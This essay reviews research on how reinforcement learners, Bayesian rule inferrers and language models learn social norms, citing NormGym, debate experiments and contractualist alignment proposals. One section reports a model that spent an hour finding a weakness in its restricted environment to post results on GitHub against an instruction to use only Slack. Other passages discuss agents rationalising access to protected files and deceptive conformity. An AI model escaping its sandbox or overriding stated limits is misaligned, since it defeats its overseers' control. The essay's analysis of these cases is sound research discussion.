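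### How far reinforcement learning has caught up

The berry-field agents date from 2020, and reinforcement learners have since become more economical. Researchers often test this with the Atari 100k benchmark, described in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). An agent gets 100,000 interactions with each of 26 Atari games, which is a little under two hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second. Tsividis and colleagues had put the needs of model-free learners at tens or even hundreds of hours. The benchmark scores each agent by

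score = (agent's points − random play) / (human points − random play)

so that 0 means no better than random and 1 means as good as the human player.

In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* named EfficientZero V2 as the best performer on this benchmark. EfficientZero V2 plans by searching through possible future moves before each action. But the paper also singled out BBF, a model-free agent that improves its performance by periodically resetting its network and gradually changing its training settings. Model-free learning therefore need not be extremely slow. If similar methods worked in the berry field with 100,000 steps, the ratio would fall from 33,000 to about 330 without any agent inferring a rule.

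Methods that learn Atari games from 100,000 interactions might not work as well in the berry field. An Atari game keeps the same rules throughout training, but the other 23 agents in the berry field were also learning, so actions that earned reward early on might not do so later. Even 100,000 interactions is about 100 times as many as people needed for the simpler games that Tsividis and colleagues used.

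The 2026 NormGym results suggest that norms remain hard for reinforcement learners. Learners trained from scratch did far worse after a million steps for each norm than the best language model did after 200. The apparent ratio of at least 5,000 to 1 leaves out the enormous amount of human writing the language model had already learned from. Counting only people's experience in a new group likewise leaves out the other rules they learned in childhood.

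### What rule inference costs in computation

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that their learner's efficiency requires more computation. We can roughly estimate how much it needs to plan on behalf of the other agents. The agents plan every two steps, or 150 times in a 300-step episode, by simulating up to 20 steps ahead. If the learner plans separately for each of 68 candidates and three other agents, with one simulation each time, it simulates 68 × 3 × 150 × 20, or about 612,000, steps per episode. The agents make several passes each time they plan, so the true figure could be in the millions. The learner would then be learning from 300 real steps plus an amount of simulated experience not far from what the berry agents had.

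EMPA avoids much of this computation because it learns about objects. To check whether red blocks destroy blue ones, it only has to observe what happens when they touch, and it plans under only the most probable description. Norms, by contrast, affect what people choose to do, and predicting those choices requires a separate plan for each candidate rule.

A longer list of possible rules requires only a few more examples, but it can require vastly more computation if several rules may hold at once. A computer that checked a billion combinations of rules a second would need more than 9,000 years to go through all 2⁶⁸ once. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore update each rule separately, but this method also infers some false rules.

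They suggest two ways to reduce the computation. The first is to have a program use the observations to propose a few promising rules, so that the learner tests only those. The second, which they call amortised inference, is to train a network in advance to go straight from observations to probable rules. This moves the computation to an earlier stage, so a fair comparison would have to include the network's training.

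Whether it is worth using more computation to learn from less experience depends on where the experience comes from. Köster and colleagues could run 100 copies of their game at once, and mistakes in the simulation harmed no one. For an agent that learns among people, ten seconds of computation is worthwhile if it prevents one theft. But an agent that has to respond within a fraction of a second may not have time to plan for everyone around it, while a trained network can choose an action almost immediately.

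### An experiment that would measure the gap

To find out how much of the gap comes from inferring rules, researchers could start with a model-free learner like those in the berry field and turn it into a rule learner one change at a time, in a single game:

| Change to the model-free learner | What a drop in the experience needed would measure |
|---|---|
| Train it first to see, move and gather apples in a world without rules | The cost of ordinary skills |
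| Put it in a group that already follows settled rules | The cost of creating a norm |
| Give it the conditions in the candidate rules as features | The value of a restricted hypothesis space |
| Let it learn from what others do as well as from sanctions | The value of conduct as evidence |
| Replace its stored values with explicit rules and a planner | The value of representing rules |

The order of the changes could affect the results, so researchers should test every combination. For example, watching others may help much more once the learner can tell whose plot they are on. Five changes give 32 combinations, which would take 416 runs at 13 runs per combination, the number Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used. A few combinations would take extra work, because a learner that infers rules but has no features to build them from would need some way to invent its own.

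All the learners should aim for the same target, such as complying on 95% of the occasions when they could break a rule, in layouts they haven't seen. They should also have to gather a reasonable number of apples. Otherwise a learner that stood still would meet the target for every prohibition, and one that believed nine false rules, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's did on average, might look better than it is.

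For each learner, the researchers would record how many steps it took, how many actions by others it observed, how many rules it broke and how much computation it used. They should report any earlier training separately. These measures could rank the learners differently. For example, a value learner that watches others might need more steps than a rule learner but break hardly any more rules, so the difference would matter little to the people whose apples are at stake.

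At least one version of the test should include a rule that isn't among the candidates, such as the earlier ban on picking from a tree in the year after its planter's death. A learner limited to the list would reach the target only by luck, however long it watched. A slower learner that could discover new features might eventually reach it, and the ratio would then favor the slower learner.

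## What the gap implies for the design of artificial agents

Whatever its exact size, the gap matters most when an agent's mistakes affect real people. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot in a care home, which has to learn unwritten rules about where it can move without disturbing residents, when it may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. If the robot needed 140 scoldings, like the slow learner in the earlier orchard example, and got two a day, it would take 70 days to learn the rules. If the home changed its routines every two months, they would change before the robot had learned them.

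*Reading the Room* argues that norms vary too much and change too fast for training data to keep up, so retraining the robot for each home wouldn't help much. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could use a shared record of honking to adapt to a city's driving habits. But some car still has to provoke the honking, and drivers also honk to warn of danger, so some entries in the record would be misleading.

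The argument is weaker for an agent that already knows a lot about people. A robot built on a language model doesn't have to hit anyone to learn that hitting is wrong. It still has to learn the rules that differ from one home to the next, though breaking most of them is only a nuisance. But a ban on peanuts in the east wing may look as arbitrary as a rule about the television until someone mentions a resident's allergy. Since the robot can't always tell which odd rules matter, it should learn all of them with as few violations as possible.

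### Language models as a third kind of learner

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of writing to predict the next piece of text. This training is slow, because each prediction error changes the network's weights only slightly. But the trained model can pick up a rule from a few examples or a single sentence in its prompt, the text it receives when somebody uses it, without any change to its weights. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of such examples to temporary programming.

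Language models therefore don't fit neatly into either account. They learn slowly during training, from text more than from sanctions, and quickly afterwards. The quick learning could in principle be Bayesian. If the keepers' behaviour depends on which rule they follow, the best prediction of what they will do next is

P(next action | observations) = sum over rules of P(next action | rule) × P(rule | observations)

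A network that predicted perfectly would behave as if it were updating the probabilities of rules, even if it stored no list of them.

Actual models fall well short of this in NormGym, Li and colleagues' simulated café and shop tests, which cover 50 norms in four families. The table gives the share of tests in the familiar layout that each model passed by finishing its task without any violation.

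| What the norm governs | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: where an agent may go | 69% | 69% | 100% |
| Procedure: how or when it may move | 48% | 45% | 85% |
| Coordination: how agents queue | 67% | 21% | 92% |
| Allocation: who gets which seat or door | 30% | 48% | 85% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the most trouble discovering the queueing norms, such as standing in a zigzag. This is surprising because anyone in the queue shows the norm to everyone else.

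The models learned mostly from their own violations, which is partly reasonable. A newcomer acts on its current belief about the norm, so a penalty for its own move usually contradicts that belief, while a penalty for somebody else's may not. But this doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol kept its false belief about distance despite 173 unpunished moves by others. Its prompt included only the last ten steps and a record of violations, but it would still have seen about 30 of those moves at a time.

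The models' beliefs improved mostly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being penalised. Human players reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both observation and penalties. The models also gave a confidence score with each belief, so researchers could test more directly how Bayesian the models are by comparing changes in those scores with what Bayes' rule requires.

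Further training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its success rate rose from zero to at most 13.7% (seven of 51 tests). The best result came from training the model both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke the norm. Even after this training, the model's beliefs hardly changed when it observed others. Larger models might benefit more.

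### Copying habits that nobody enforces

*Reading the Room* tests language models in debates. A newcomer discusses difficult exam questions with two other models that follow one of 48 invented norms, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response." and it loses the benefit of their reasoning. Newcomers that had only a record of the last ten debates largely failed to follow the norms, even with a strong model. They did better with an added module that edited their messages to fit the norm.

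The researchers then gave the other debaters personal quirks that nobody enforced, and newcomers copied the quirks along with the norm. In one case the norm was to include a particular symbol, but the module's description of it also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". Newcomers kept copying even when the researchers limited answers to 200 words and introduced quirks that took many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. With the strongest model in the module, accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell by more than half. Children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

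A learner that assumes norms are shared would have an advantage here. If one debater writes everything in lower case, the other doesn't, and they keep answering each other, the learner can infer that lower case isn't compulsory.

NormGym gives a more favourable result. Li and colleagues took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that carried no penalty. The model still passed every test for six of the norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. But it had already mastered these norms, and in NormGym a red cross appears right after the offending move, whereas "No response." could refer to anything in the message.

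### Letting a language model propose the rules

A hybrid learner could use a language model to propose rules and a Bayesian procedure to estimate how probable each one is. The model would take a record of what people did and generate a few rules that might explain it. A program would turn each rule into a test of which actions it forbids, calculate how probable the observed behaviour would be under the rule, and update the rule's probability. If every rule fitted badly, the program would prompt the model for more rules.

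Using a language model to propose rules could help with two weaknesses of the Bayesian learners described earlier. One is that they can't discover a rule outside their hypothesis space. A language model trained on text about mourning customs might suggest that nobody picks from a tree in the year after its planter's death, provided the record includes who planted each tree.

The other is computation, since five proposals instead of 68 candidates give only 32 possible combinations of rules. By the earlier rough estimate, testing all 32 would take about 288,000 simulated steps per episode, less than half of what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner needs to test its 68 candidates separately. The hybrid could therefore evaluate rules together and avoid adopting two when one explains the evidence.

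An agent that gets its priors from a language model and updates them by Bayes' rule could still count the same evidence twice. Suppose a rule's prior should be 0.05 and the observations multiply its odds by 20, so its posterior should be 0.51. If the language model is given the observations before it rates the rule's plausibility, its rating may already be 0.51. The Bayesian procedure then multiplies the odds by 20 again and arrives at 0.95. Designers could avoid this by getting the plausibility ratings from a model that hasn't been given the observations.

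One module in *Reading the Room* does the first half of this job. It writes down a rule from transcripts of successful debates, then edits the newcomer's message to follow it. It doesn't calculate the rule's probability, and it copied debaters' quirks. A Bayesian step might have rejected quirks that only one debater displayed. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related combination, in which language models translate ordinary language into precise symbols and other algorithms reason with them. The paper's experiment relied on prompts and didn't test this combination.

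### Training on ratings and on written principles

Developers also train models to follow general standards before the models encounter any particular group. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and the model then learns to produce answers that score well. This resembles learning from approval and disapproval.

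Anthropic's Constitutional AI method starts with written principles. As Levine and colleagues describe it, the model drafts an answer, criticises it using the principles and revises it, and developers train the model on the revised answers. Further answers are then judged against the principles, and developers use the judgments to train a network that supplies rewards. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the model learns to reason about written policies before answering.

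Training on written principles is not equivalent to rule induction, because the developers state the rules and the model does not have to infer them from conduct. Both of the methods that use principles also involve reinforcement learning. Training on ratings is not equivalent to habit learning either, because ratings can convey a rule if the people giving them follow one consistently. Ratings and principles are different kinds of evidence, but the network stores what it learns from either in its weights. Only its behaviour in new situations can show whether it has learned something like a rule.

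Researchers could adapt the experiment with the rat that has eaten its fill. They could train one model on ratings and another on principles until both behave alike, then tell both that one rule no longer applies. A model following the stated rule should change its behavior at once, while one acting from something like habit should keep behaving as before.

People can also read a set of principles and object to one of them, which is harder to do with thousands of ratings. Levine and colleagues note that Constitutional AI reduces the cost of human labelling but needs more computation, because the model has to write, criticise and rewrite each answer. Either kind of training can teach a model to look for local rules and give it a reason to follow them, but neither can supply the rules of a particular orchard.

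### Knowing a rule and obeying it

A model can break a rule even when it is told the rule and does not have to infer it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on the public website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its results on GitHub.

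In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's report as evidence of a classic failure, in which a model completes its task by means the user obviously doesn't want. The GitHub post could also have happened because the model gave priority to the contest's instructions, or because it lost track of its own instructions, since OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long tasks. But the blocked access should have reminded the model of its instructions, and it spent an hour getting round the block.

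Better inference would not have helped, because the model had received the rule in plain words. As in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's framework, an agent can become certain of a rule through inference, but its designers have to give it a motive to obey.

Without that motive, learning norms faster could even be harmful. An agent that knows exactly what people punish also knows what it can get away with. *Reading the Room* warns that models good at adopting social conventions could make deceptive conformity and manipulation easier.

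### False, unfair and rigid rules

An agent strongly motivated to follow rules may follow some that it shouldn't. About two thirds of the rules that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner adopted were false. Suppose a care robot never sees anybody enter a bedroom after ten at night and concludes that entering is forbidden. Perhaps no resident has needed help at that hour, in which case the robot might not help the first one who does.

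Some real rules are bad. Vinitsky and colleagues note that norms can preserve inefficient economic systems or discriminate unfairly against groups. If the keepers never let recent arrivals use the well, a Bayesian learner can infer that rule as quickly as a harmless one. When it complies, it gives the next newcomer more evidence for the rule. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's framework, designers could set the penalty for breaking such a rule to zero, but someone would first have to identify the rule as unfair.

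Even a good rule can cause harm if an agent applies it too rigidly. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) contrasts explicit rules, which are precise but rigid, with social norms, which can adapt through ordinary interaction. Levine and colleagues give the example of a sign that restricts a road to emergency vehicles. An agent has to understand what the rule is for to apply it well, because it may be fine for a doctor to drive past the sign in an ordinary car to reach a patient, but not for an ambulance driver to use the road for a social visit.

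### Asking what people would agree to

Levine and colleagues base their proposal on contractualism, the view that people with different interests should follow the principles they would agree to under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement for every decision would take too long, so they suggest that people use shortcuts, many of which rely on earlier agreements, and that AI systems should do the same. An agent could follow a rule, compare the case with a precedent, ask what would happen if everybody acted that way, simulate a negotiation, or bring the affected people together to negotiate.

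The agent chooses the method with the highest value of

expected [product of everyone's gains − cost of using the method]

Each person's gain is the difference between the outcome and what they would have had without an agreement. The gains are multiplied together, so an even split scores well. If two people can share a total gain of 6, splitting it 3 and 3 gives a product of 9, while 5 and 1 gives 5. The cost includes computation and the effort of getting information from people.

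Suppose a keeper is away and a storm will ruin the ripe apples on his plot by morning. If the newcomer picks them and the two share them equally, each gains 3. If the newcomer obeys the rule, neither gains anything. Say that following the rule automatically reduces the payoff by 0.1 and simulating a negotiation reduces it by 2. Simulation is worthwhile if the chance that breaking the rule would benefit both of them is more than about 21%, since 9 × 0.21 − 2 is about −0.1. On an ordinary day that chance is tiny, so the newcomer should follow the rule.

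Levine and colleagues tested this approach by prompting four language models to judge 240 situations that an AI agent might face, such as deciding whether to open an unreachable research collaborator's protected file. Following the rule was best for everyone in the 120 easy cases, but in the 120 hard cases breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule normally protects.

- Models that used rules wrote short responses and did very well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones.
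- Models that simulated a negotiation did almost perfectly on both kinds of case but wrote the longest responses.
- Models that first chose between the two methods fell in between, and usually saved the simulation for hard cases. This prompt helped the smallest model, o4-mini, most.

The scoring gave the simulated negotiation an advantage because Levine and colleagues decided the correct answers themselves, using the same standard of mutual benefit that the negotiation prompt told the models to apply. The results show that a prompt can get models to put more effort into cases that seem to need it. To find out whether the answers are acceptable, researchers would have to ask people in the position of those affected.

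A more serious objection is that an agent could wrongly conclude that someone would consent. An agent trying to finish its task has a reason to decide that the owner of a protected file would let it in. A fixed rule against opening protected files is less flexible, but it is harder for the agent to reason its way around. Levine and colleagues include real negotiation among the methods, especially for new situations that affect several parties, but the agent still has to recognise when to stop simulating people and ask them.

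Simulated agreement might also expose some unfair norms, since the recent arrivals would be unlikely to agree to stay away from the well. But the formula measures only what people gain compared with having no agreement, so if the old families already control the well, they can keep most of that advantage.

### Norms as patterns to complete

Leibo and colleagues argue that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text, and that social behaviour does not depend on maximising rewards. A person in effect asks, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" and acts on the answer. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* presents a longer version of the theory.

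In one example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that eating apples is forbidden, that continuation becomes less likely. The prohibition is part of the context, so the theory doesn't need to assign a penalty to breaking it. Sanctions also work as context. Seeing a keeper scold somebody changes what an onlooker is likely to do, even though the scolding did the onlooker no harm.

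The theory distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state and hold in memory, from implicit norms, which repetition has built into the network's weights. Explicit norms can become implicit with practice. Leibo and colleagues think implicit norms usually override explicit ones when the two conflict, and they compare this to the finding that changing a language model's weights shapes its behaviour more reliably than prompting does.

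Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory explains the same facts as theories based on reward, and is simpler because researchers don't have to choose the rewards. This is questionable, because the theory replaces a few numbers with an enormous network trained on human writing, which already contains many of the norms the theory is meant to explain. Leibo and colleagues accept that their approach explains less about where culture came from and how children acquire it.

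Leibo and colleagues define a norm by the sanctions that support it, so people who complete patterns must be able to distinguish what others enforce from what they merely do. Language models are the theory's example of pattern completion, and in the debates in *Reading the Room* they copied both kinds of behavior. Leibo and colleagues could reply that people have had much more practice at noticing disapproval, but they would then have to explain how that practice teaches people to distinguish the two.

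The theory also seems to fit the GitHub case a little too easily. The contest's instructions supplied a familiar pattern, and the model followed it instead of a single instruction to use Slack. But if the model had used Slack, the theory could have explained that just as well, because the instruction was also in the context. To make a real prediction, the theory would have to specify in advance which part of the context should matter more.

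The distinction between memory and weights is still useful to designers. Training a norm into the weights should make it harder for a user to talk the agent out of it, which is desirable for a rule against hurting people. But according to Leibo and colleagues, such norms change through repetition, and good arguments change them no more than bad ones do. An agent would do better to keep local rules in memory, so that if the keepers decided next spring to share all their apples, it could start picking next door the same day.
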